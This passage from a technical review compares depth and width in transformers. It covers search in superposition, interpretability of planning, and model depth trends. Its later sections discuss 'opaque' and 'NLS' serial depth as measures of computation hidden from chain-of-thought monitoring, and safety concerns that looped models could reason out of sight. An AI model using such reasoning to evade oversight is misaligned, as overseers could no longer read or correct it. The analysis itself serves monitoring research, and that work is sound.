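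Vompa and Tammet tested a repeated layer on their deduction problems, where the model answers in one pass. On problems of up to six rounds, a single layer run eight times reached 96% accuracy, compared with 89% for eight different layers, both with feedforward blocks. The single layer has about an eighth of the layer parameters, so using fewer parameters did not reduce accuracy when the number of serial stages stayed the same. Deduction suits a repeated layer particularly well because it applies the same operation in every round.

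### Adding experts

Mixture-of-experts models are wide in a different way, since they contain many feedforward networks but use only a few for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) tested the effect of adding experts while keeping the number of active parameters constant. Performance on memory tasks kept improving, but performance on reasoning tasks leveled off. This happened both in small models trained on graph problems and on retrieving stored facts, and in language models tested on mathematics and general knowledge.

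The paper also proves that no number of experts of a certain width can solve some graph problems that a slightly wider ordinary transformer can solve. Chen and colleagues' theorem about chains of tables likewise allows any number of experts and limits only the width of the attention layers. Both results concern how much information a model can move between tokens. Adding experts does not increase that amount, because each expert processes one token at a time.

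In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) trained groups of models with fixed compute budgets, varying their total and active parameters. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token reasoned more accurately. Recall improved as total parameters increased, whereas reasoning was best at an intermediate ratio of training data to parameters. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra test-time compute changed this pattern.

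Abnar and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that sparse and dense models with equal pretraining loss performed about equally well on most tasks, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. This fits the idea that some tasks depend on how much computation a model does for each token, and not only on how much it has learned.

If so, a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how well it can search, since extra experts add neither computation per token nor layers. The knowledge stored in those experts could still shorten some searches by supplying the results of common sequences of steps. But standard mathematics benchmarks usually let models write out their steps, so they provide little evidence of how experts affect reasoning within a single pass. These studies also measured what experts add at a given depth, not how many experts are needed to replace a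 missing layer.

### Training difficulty

Deep models are harder to train than shallow ones, so an experiment that uses the same settings for every shape may underestimate the value of depth. In the routing experiments, a 42-layer model's training diverged unless Luo and colleagues multiplied each layer's output by a number before adding it to the stream. This number starts at zero and changes during training, so at first every layer passes its input through unaltered.

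The deduction models also depended on being trained to write out derivations as well as answer directly. The derivations were in a part of the text that the models could not access when answering directly. Without this training, direct accuracy on problems of up to six rounds was 66% with eight layers, 54% with 16 and 62% with 32. With it, the 16-layer model reached 97%. An experiment without the derivations would have suggested that extra layers were useless.

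Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, found the same problem with analogies. Their models learned two sets of items with matching relationships and had to find an item's counterpart in the other set. Deeper models did worse under the standard settings, but trying several learning rates restored their performance. Wider models, with 512-dimensional vectors, also learned the analogies less easily than those with 128 or 256 dimensions.

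Poor training settings could also explain some results that favor width. For example, *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports a higher language-modeling loss for a 64-layer model than for a wider 32-layer model of about the same size. A fair comparison would tune the settings separately for each shape, which multiplies the number of training runs.

### Parameters, computation and time

Two models with the same number of parameters may differ in how much computation they do and how long they take. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, deeper models did slightly more arithmetic than shallower ones of the same size, and the time per training step grew roughly linearly with the number of layers. Since most of the benefit of depth came from the first few layers, Petty and colleagues recommended making transformers shallower than usual for a given number of parameters.

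Comparing models with similar running times instead can lead to the opposite recommendation. In the routing experiments without beam search, the 42-layer model with vectors of 128 took 2.0 minutes to solve 10,000 problems, and the 6-layer model with vectors of 512 took 1.7 minutes. The deep model's excess length was 0.070%, compared with 0.190% for the wide model. The wide model had more than twice as many parameters and used more computation, but this did not make up for having fewer layers.

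### Tasks that favor depth or width

The choice of task can largely determine the result. Vompa and Tammet sorted their problems by the number of rounds of deduction and removed many of the clues that would let a model guess the answer. In their original random problems, provable conclusions tended to appear more often in the rules, so a model could do better than chance by counting how often a conclusion appeared. They added near-identical pairs of problems with opposite answers, which made counting much less useful. Such a task measures what depth contributes when a model can't easily avoid a long chain of deductions, but ordinary reasoning problems may offer more shortcuts.

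Some other tasks can be solved without the steps they seem to require. Minegishi and colleagues tested whether models could combine two relationships, such as "Alice is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Carol's father", and even a one-layer transformer learned to do it. But their default setup had only ten items in each set and 10,000 possible labels for the 90 connections between them. Almost every connection therefore had a unique label, and a model could usually identify the final item from the second label alone, without working out the intermediate one. So their finding that wider models combine relationships better does not show that width replaced a step.

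Both problems are smaller in the routing task. Luo and colleagues did not build it around a chain of fixed length, and it requires choosing among alternatives. It is therefore the best evidence here on planning, but the rate at which width can replace depth comes from vectors of only 128 to 512 numbers. That fourfold range is too small to show whether the width needed to replace a layer grows polynomially or exponentially. The experiments also don't show whether the same rate would hold for the much longer vectors of large language models, or for routes with many more cities than the 100 used in training.

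## Inspection of trained networks: many candidates evaluated in one layer

The training experiments mostly measured accuracy, which does not show whether a network worked through a problem's steps or found a shortcut. Researchers can check by inspecting the trained network with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a particular item, such as a node of a graph, from the network's vectors. In an intervention, researchers change part of a vector and see whether the output changes. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a successful probe supports only a weak claim, roughly that the information is present. Explaining what the network does with that information requires an intervention. For search, researchers also need to find out whether the network compares its candidates or merely holds several of them.

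### Room for candidates in one layer

The simplest way for a layer to handle many candidates is to put each at its own token position. A layer can also handle several candidates within one position, where different attention heads collect information about different candidates and different neurons test them. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. A planner could use such a neuron to check that the walker can reach a room and that the room has a door to the exit. With one neuron per test, a layer of 16,384 neurons can perform 16,384 such tests at once.

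Superposition allows several candidates to share one vector. The network gives each possible candidate i a direction wᵢ and stores the sum

h = Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the candidate is active and 0 otherwise. To check for a candidate, a later layer measures how far h points in that candidate's direction. A vector of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If there are more candidates than that, some directions overlap, and checking for one candidate also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference.

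For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap between two candidates is typically about 1/64. If 100 other candidates are active, their overlaps mostly cancel and add up to about 0.16, which is small enough to tell a 1 from a 0. In the worst case, the overlaps all have the same sign and add up to about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that works for every combination needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active candidates, or roughly 10,000 dimensions for 100 candidates. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the vector needs a width only linear in that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. But such decoders are usually iterative, so a network would probably need extra layers to run one.

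### Computing with overlapping candidates

Storing candidates is easier than computing with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of m true-or-false features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would require a very wide layer.

In their construction, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are true. To find out whether features A and B are both true, the next layer averages all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons also respond to other true features, but different neurons have different subsets, so averaging shrinks the false signals. With d neurons and s true features, the largest error is on the order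 of

s² (log m)² / √d

Doubling the number of true features therefore quadruples the error, and offsetting that increase takes 16 times as many neurons.

If s is fixed, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, or roughly as √m if the input features are themselves in superposition. But these rates omit large factors. The proof uses about (log m)⁸ neurons, divided by the square of the permitted error. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million with natural logarithms, ten times the number of pairs. Ignoring constants, the construction uses fewer neurons than one per pair only above about 10,000 features. A tighter analysis might lower this threshold, but the theorem alone does not show that superposition saves neurons at ordinary sizes.

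Hänni and colleagues also show how one layer can replace several. They rewrite an L-level circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates as a weighted sum of ANDs of up to 2ᴸ features each. One wide layer can compute all these ANDs using 2ᴸ − 1 smaller networks in parallel, so replacing ten levels takes 1,023 networks. The width grows exponentially with the number of levels replaced, as it does for the folds of the sawtooth.

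For long computations, the construction keeps the levels in order and gives each its own layer. Each layer adds interference error to what it receives, and the total can grow exponentially, so every computing layer is followed by an error-correction layer that pushes values near 0 or 1 closer to those values. A network built this way can run a circuit of width m with a width of about m^(2/3) × s², ignoring logarithmic factors. But it needs 2L layers to run L levels, so superposition in this construction reduces width but increases depth.

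Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on such savings. They considered networks whose parameters determine which functions they compute, for example a chosen list of m′ pairs of features to combine with AND. There are so many possible lists that the parameters must contain on the order of m′ log m′ bits to specify one. A layer of n neurons has about n² parameters, so if each holds a constant number of bits, n neurons can compute at most

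O(n² / log n)

functions. For 16,384 neurons this is about 19 million, ignoring constants. By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can merely store may grow exponentially with n. The bound holds for any activation function or pattern of connections, and does not rely on an unproved conjecture.

Hänni and colleagues' layer computes a huge number of ANDs with few neurons, but it doesn't break this limit. It always computes the AND of every pair, so its parameters don't have to specify which ones to compute. A later layer that used particular pairs would need parameters to pick them out.

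Adler and Shavit came close to their own limit with an error-free network that computes m′ ANDs using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. The main technique sends each input to a small group of shared neurons assigned to a particular output. This version assumes that only a constant number of features are true at once. Allowing v true features multiplies the number of neurons by about v × 2ᵛ × log m, and for v = 20 the first two factors alone come to about 21 million.

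Suppose a planner has three choices per move and evaluates each plan with a separate function. With one function per neuron, 16,384 neurons cover all plans of up to eight moves. At the theoretical limit of 19 million functions, superposition could in principle extend this to 15 moves, not quite double the length. But the constructions work only when nearly all features are inactive, and a planner that tries every plan has all of them active at the same time. Superposition is therefore better suited to storing many specialized tests, few of which apply to any one input, than to scoring millions of plans in parallel.

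It is less clear how far trained networks use these methods. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which small networks learned their technique of shared groups through ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model for the pairwise-AND problem that does not come near the theoretical limits, partly because its designers gave it plenty of parameters. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear probe could extract the AND of every pair from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe can therefore find a combination of features that the network never learned to use, which is a good reason to ask for evidence from interventions.

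### A search frontier in one vector

The clearest example of search in superposition comes from latent reasoning, where the model feeds its vectors back in as input. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one such method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). In the paper's task, the prompt lists the connections of a directed graph, a starting node and two possible destinations, and the model has to identify the only one reachable from the start.

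They construct a transformer with two layers that solves this for any graph up to a chosen size. Each token has its own direction, and the first vector is the direction of the starting node. Each step then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, the token that marks the end of each connection copies in the connection's source and target.
2. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every connection whose source it already contains, and adds the targets to itself.
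3. The MLP removes weak signals left over from irrelevant connections and gives all the remaining nodes equal weight.
4. The model feeds the result back in as the next input.

After c steps, the vector is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c moves of the start, |V_c| is the size of that set, and u_v is the direction of node v. In the maze with three doors per room, the vector would contain four rooms after one step and 121 after four. To answer, the model checks how strongly each of the two destinations appears in the final vector and picks the stronger.

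The number of steps, each of which feeds one vector back into the model, must be at least the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of moves needed to get from any node to another reachable node. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning takes on the order of n² tokens for n nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 20, the first approach uses 20 vectors and the second about a million tokens. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, so the gap may be smaller.

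Only the breadth of the search is parallel, because each step must start from the rooms the previous step reached. Twenty steps of two layers each therefore take 40 layers in sequence. Path doubling would take only five rounds here, but it needs a table of a million entries, while this method needs one direction for each of the 1,000 rooms.

The construction also avoids interference by giving the vectors enough dimensions for every token to have a direction at right angles to the others. The vector is a superposition because it adds up many nodes, but it does not hold more nodes than it has dimensions. Zhu and colleagues note that nearly perpendicular directions could make it more compact. The vector also records which nodes the search has reached, but not how. That is enough to choose between two destinations, but a planner that needed the route would have to trace it back through the earlier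 vectors, which is another serial chain.

### What the trained model learned

To see whether training produces such a solution, the team trained a two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers on graph problems that take three or four moves. Using fed-back vectors, the model solved almost all of them. Two other two-layer models, one that wrote out its steps and one that answered directly, each solved about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 12-layer model that wrote out its steps solved 83%.

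The model's first layer copied sources and targets as in the construction. The table shows the second layer's average attention to different groups of connections at each step. The frontier consists of connections from nodes that the search has just reached, and the last row covers the frontier connections on the correct path.

| Connections | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
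| From nodes not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From any reached node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| On the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The correct connection gets only about 1.2 times as much attention as the average frontier connection in the first step, but nearly four times as much by the fourth. The trained model is therefore more selective than the construction, which weights all reached nodes equally. The fed-back vectors are likewise more similar to frontier nodes than to other reached nodes, and most similar to nodes on the correct path.

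The researchers suspected that training on the correct path caused this bias, so they trained another model to predict a randomly chosen frontier node at each intermediate step. This model was just as accurate, and its vectors showed a similar pattern.

All this evidence comes from observing attention and similarity. The researchers did not remove a node from a vector to see whether the answer changed. The observations show that many candidates are present, and the task requires comparing the two destinations at the end. But they do not establish that the extra weight on the correct path comes from comparing branches during the search.

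### Why training keeps several branches

It is surprising that the fed-back vectors contain many nodes, because the training examples show only one correct path. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified version of the second layer. A single number, μ, sets how strongly the layer attends to connections from nodes already in the vector. When the layer expands the set, node v gets the weight

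β_v = λ_v + μ × (sum of λ_u over all nodes u with a connection to v)

where λ is a node's previous weight, or zero if the vector did not contain it. If μ is zero, the search never moves. If μ is very large, nodes with many incoming connections dominate, and the model in effect commits to one of them for a reason that has little to do with the destination.

Training on single paths usually stops μ from growing too large. In many examples the correct next node is not the one with the most incoming connections, so a model with a very large μ would confidently predict the wrong node. The proof shows that μ then rises to a finite value and stays there, so several branches keep comparable weight. If training instead rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, μ grows without limit.

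Experiments matched the first prediction. During training on the first fed-back vector, the model's preference for frontier connections rose for about 125 passes through the data and then leveled off. The trained model solved 96.2% of test problems. It also expanded the frontier correctly in the third and fourth steps before it had trained on more than two steps, so it had learned a repeatable operation. The proof assumes that the first layer already copies connections correctly, and it uses a simpler kind of attention than real transformers use. It explains how several branches can survive training, but not how a model learns which one is best.

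### MUX

*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, July 2026) trains the fed-back vectors to hold particular contents. It divides written reasoning into short spans and forms a weighted sum of the words in each span. It then trains one vector per span to produce this sum when projected onto the model's vocabulary. In a search problem, each span lists the whole frontier at one step, so each vector learns to represent a set of candidates.

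They prove that one vector per step can hold everything breadth-first search needs, which is the current frontier and all the nodes found so far. The proof shows that the previous vector and the graph determine each new vector, but not that a transformer with a given number of layers can compute it in one pass. *Reasoning by Superposition*, by contrast, gives an explicit two-layer network.

The researchers tested the method on two search tasks. In the first, the model receives a list of numbers and has to find the smallest non-negative total it can make by putting a plus or minus sign before each. In the second, it receives five cards with values from 1 to 5 and has to determine whether adding, subtracting and multiplying them from left to right can give 24. The number of fed-back vectors equaled the depth of the search, so a model that followed one possibility per vector could not cover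 every possibility.

| Method | Signed sums | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written reasoning | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| CoT2, another latent method | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

On the signed sums, the team projected each vector onto the vocabulary. The five strongest words included 90.4% of the frontier for MUX, but only 13.6% for Coconut. Since five words can't cover much of a large set, most of these frontiers must have been small. The result is also less surprising than the patterns in the two-layer graph model, because the training targets were lists of the frontier. Coconut still solved 92.8% of the problems, so a model can do well without storing its candidates in a readable form.

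Suleymanzade and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the model uses the contents of these vectors. When answering mathematics problems, a MUX model paid more attention to its fed-back vectors than a model trained with a rival method did, but less than if it had spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. In another test on mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 48.2% as they trained more of the vectors on written reasoning. Neither test checked whether changing a candidate inside a vector would change the answer. This matters because other researchers, whom they cite, found that latent-reasoning models trained mainly on final answers often do well without relying much on their fed-back vectors. Coconut trains models this way, so the same doubt applies to the graph experiments.

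### Climbing a tree from the goal

Fed-back vectors add serial steps, whereas *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines what a fixed number of layers can do. It studies an ordinary six-layer model with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The model receives the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. At each fork, it has to compute in a single forward pass which branch leads to the goal. The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

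The model works backward from the goal. The first layer combines each connection's two nodes at one position. Each later layer finds the connection that leads to the current node and moves up one level, so five layers can climb five levels. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the model has only one candidate to consider at each step, whereas a search from the root might have to follow two branches at every level. The model therefore solves most of these problems without searching.

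Parallel work becomes important when the goal is more than five levels away. Some positions in the prompt are spare because they hold only a comma or because the model has already copied their contents elsewhere. At these positions, the same layers trace paths up from other nodes of the tree. If the model has traced the path from G up to B at the final position and the path from B up to A at a spare one, it can join the two paths and continue from A. Much of this work is speculative, since the early layers trace segments that may not be used at the final position.

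Interventions support both parts of this account. Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climbing by replacing a layer's attention output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. The swap should make no difference if the layer only passes on that node, and it preserved close to 100% of performance for paths within the model's reach. They tested the spare positions by replacing the vectors there with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four levels and very little at five, but it had a significant effect on longer ones, so the partial paths at those positions do affect the output on longer paths.

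The model picks a segment by matching it to the path it already has. It does not appear to evaluate the segments by scoring them against one another. When no segment fits, it falls back on a heuristic, favoring children of the current node that are not dead ends. In these small trees, long paths leave few other branches, so the heuristic is often right.

### Merging paths at every node

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so working backward no longer avoids a choice between branches. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on graphs without cycles. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

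Whether the model learned to search depended on its training data. Simple random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a model trained on them did poorly on harder problems, including some at a lookahead of five. The researchers therefore designed graphs that covered all lookaheads equally and offered no useful shortcuts. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes. When they limited training to lookaheads of up to 12, the model could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher.

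The successful models searched from every node at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, a position attends to a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. In theory, the reach of these sets can double with every layer, as in path doubling, so six layers could cover up to 64 steps. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. Their training problems never needed more than 20 steps, so the full capacity was unnecessary.

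To identify these merges, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes lowered the score of the model's answer or disturbed a later step that mattered. They then changed parts of the input to find out what information each important step used. In 2,000 test problems, they looked for an unbroken chain of merges covering the path from start to goal. They found one for almost all problems in the well-trained models, but did not find this pattern in an untrained model. The merges therefore affected the output, although the method does not rule out that the models also used other rules of thumb.

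Here too, the parallel work involves little comparison. The model computes which nodes each node can reach, then uses this to find a neighbor of the start that leads to the goal. Any valid path counts as correct, so the model never has to compare valid paths. Comparing their lengths or weights would require it to store more than a set of reachable nodes.

The method also became hard to learn on larger graphs. The researchers trained 14 eight-layer models from different random starting points at each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum increased. With the maximum fixed at 31 nodes, wider models reached a mediocre solution sooner but were no quicker to find the correct one. Models trained to write out a depth-first search needed fewer layers, but they also did worse as graphs grew.

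These failures probably occurred because training did not find a method that the network had enough layers to carry out. Path merging needs only about five layers to cover 31 nodes, plus a few for preparation. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger models or different training methods might succeed.

### Rhymes, chess moves and box-pushing plans

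The path-finding models were trained on artificial problems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit".

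Interventions showed that these candidates affected the line the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. So the model held at least two possible endings in parallel, and the ending it favored shaped the words that came before it. But there was no sign that it had worked out a line for each ending and compared them. The two words may have been the strongest associations with the rhyme and the subject.

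Chess gives better evidence of looking ahead but less evidence of considering alternatives. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the program Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a strong move in one forward pass without external search. The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares. On selected puzzles, the researchers replaced the vector at one square with the vector from a slightly altered board. This had an unusually large effect at the square where the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, would land. Some attention heads carried information from that square back to the square of the first move.

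A probe could also predict this later move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had a single best line. The interventions show that a future move influenced the current one. But the study concentrated on positions with one clearly best line, so it provides little evidence of how many other lines the network evaluated or how it discarded them.

The most direct evidence of a network evaluating plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. For each square, probes could predict the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which a box would leave it. Together, these predictions formed a plan for the whole level.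 The plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in many parts of the board at once. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's vectors, the player usually followed it.

The network sometimes began with a plan that would not work, such as sending a box along a blocked route, and then replaced it with a better one. This looks more like evaluation than anything in the path-finding models, although the evidence comes partly from individual examples. But it happened over repeated passes, not in a single pass of fixed depth. The network runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its internal state over to the next, so the number of serial steps grows as it plays. Its plans improved over these repetitions, and it solved more levels when given extra repetitions before its first move.

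## Architecture records and scaling studies: how depth and width have grown

In the routing experiments, a model needed three to four times as many parameters to match one with twice as many layers. Developers of large language models have nevertheless scaled them mostly by making layers bigger and adding experts. Their models have become only a little deeper since 2020, and some have become shallower.

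### Layer counts since GPT-3

The table covers four models: GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Google's PaLM (540 billion), the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

| Model | Year | Layers | Vector length | Vector length per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 128 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 118 | 18,432 | 156 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 80 | 8,192 | 102 |
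| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 26 | 1,152 | 44 |

The figures for the first three models come from *The Depth Delusion*, and the Gemma figures come from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The highest layer count dates from 2022. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model with public weights, has 61 layers, about a third fewer than GPT-3.

*The Depth Delusion* also states that depth has grown faster than width from one generation of models to the next, but its own figures do not support this. From GPT-3 to PaLM, the number of layers rose by 23% and the vector length by 50%.

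The table does not include experts. A developer can add them without changing the number of layers or the vector length, so readers can infer almost nothing about a sparse model's depth from its total size.

### Counting elementary steps

Layers are a rough unit, because one layer can contain a longer chain of operations than another, and developers do not all count them the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure they call opaque serial depth. They treat the whole computation as a circuit in which every gate takes at most two numbers, and mark the points where the system produces something people can read, such as a token of text. The opaque serial depth is the longest path between two marked points in the shallowest circuit of polynomial size that computes the same function.

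Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the same function, which gives an upper limit. For the Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the calculated depth.

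They also used an automatic calculator to measure the depth of a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But they had given their design only 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens, while they measured Gemma at its maximum input length. By their formula, input length changes Gemma's depth by less than 2%, so most of the gap must come from the choice of 28 layers. The comparison shows that a developer can put 91 billion parameters into a shallow network, but it doesn't show that experts themselves reduce depth.

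The refined version by Sheffield and colleagues, which Redwood Research published in 2026, is called NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. One difference is that it defines "readable" more specifically. A chain of thought qualifies if the model first learned to produce those tokens by imitating text, code or other material that people understand, and if developers have not since repurposed the tokens to encode something else. Vectors fed back into the model and new tokens invented for reasoning do not qualify. Because the rule depends on how developers built the system, a chain of thought still counts as readable if ordinary training later makes it garbled.

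Second, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. This allows several simple operations to merge into one step. For Gemma 3 1B, it cuts the depth from 4,490 to 1,954:

- In 22 of the 26 layers, attention looks at only the last 512 tokens. It takes 45 steps, and the feedforward block takes 28.
- The other four layers look at the whole input of up to 32,768 tokens, which adds six steps to each.
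- Choosing the output token takes 32 steps.

Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula, which uses only the logarithms of width and input length, gives 1,976 for the same model, within about 1% of the detailed count. The next table applies the formula to a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context (maximum input length) of 131,072 tokens.

| Design | Steps per layer | Total steps | Increase |
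|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 5,160 | |
| Context twice as long | 87 | 5,220 | 1% |
| Vectors twice as long | 90 | 5,400 | 5% |
| Twice as many layers | 86 | 10,320 | 100% |

The 5% increase also takes more parameters than the 100% increase, since longer vectors roughly quadruple them and extra layers only double them.

### The trend in models with public weights

Redwood Research compared NLS depth with active parameters across models with public weights and found that

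depth ∝ (active parameters)^0.26

A model with ten times as many active parameters is therefore typically 1.8 times as deep, with about 5.5 times as many active parameters in each layer. Most of the extra computation goes into width.

Redwood turned this into a yearly rate by combining it with two other trends. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. The Chinchilla study of 2022 recommended increasing parameters and training data in proportion, so active parameters should grow with the square root of compute. If the exponent relating depth to parameters is rounded to ¼, depth is proportional to compute to the power ⅛ and grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. Depth then doubles every three to four years, while the number of active parameters more than doubles every year.

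This is a projection, and Redwood thinks it plausible that developers would do best to increase depth somewhat faster. Models released so far show less growth than the projection. Except for the recent Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, models with public weights have not become much deeper since GPT-4. None that writes out its reasoning has an NLS depth above 17,000.

Kimi-K3 is deeper than its size would suggest because some of its layers keep a running summary of the text, updated with each token, instead of using ordinary attention. Each update depends on the previous one, but a mathematically equivalent method computes them in parallel, so the depth rises moderately rather than in proportion to the number of tokens. Redwood considers the extra depth a real but limited reason for concern about monitoring.

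DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an outlier, but for a trivial reason. Each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive normalization procedures of 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200 steps. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it cannot do any reasoning. Without these procedures, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. Redwood treats this as a flaw in its definition. A long chain of operations is therefore useful for search only if each step can do something substantial.

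### OpenAI's frontier models

The leading closed models may differ from the public ones, and their developers do not publish layer counts. In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses a looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that several safety researchers feared the technique would spread and other companies would take it further, until models did most of their reasoning out of sight. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

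Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in response that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, considers it highly likely that Astra is looped, but points out that OpenAI has not officially confirmed this and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

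The statement sets a loose limit on Astra's depth. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and if depth grew 1.22 times a year, it would double in three and a half years. Even at the top of Pachocki's range, Astra would therefore be no deeper than the trend in public models predicts. But the increase may have come all at once. Redwood thinks OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

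Looping also makes the layer count of a model misleading. Raschka describes two small public examples:

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Times each layer runs | Layers in one forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Ouro has less than a sixtieth of GPT-3's parameters, but a signal passes through twice as many layers. Looping saves memory because the repeated layers share their weights, but running 22 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 44 different ones. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Such limits may keep developers from increasing depth quickly by looping, but they can still double it without doubling the size of the model.

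### Why developers add width

Most studies of network shape compare models by their loss, averaged over a large amount of text. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and a reduction of 0.1 nats means the model gives the right token about 10% more probability on a typical prediction.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss depends on the total number of parameters and hardly at all on the shape of the network. The same year, Levine and colleagues concluded that the best depth for large models grows only with the logarithm of the width, so each doubling of the width would call for the same number of extra layers. Both findings suggested that developers had little to gain from making big models much deeper.

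Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a more precise account of why shape seems to matter so little. They propose that

loss = a/m + b/ℓ + c/D^(1/3) + L₀

where m is the vector length, ℓ the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The letters a, b and c are constants that depend on the data and the design. In a fit to the models of the Chinchilla study, the best vector length for a given number of parameters is about 64 times the number of layers. But any ratio between about 20 and 180 adds less than 5% to the part of the loss that a better model could remove. All four models in the first table fall within that range.

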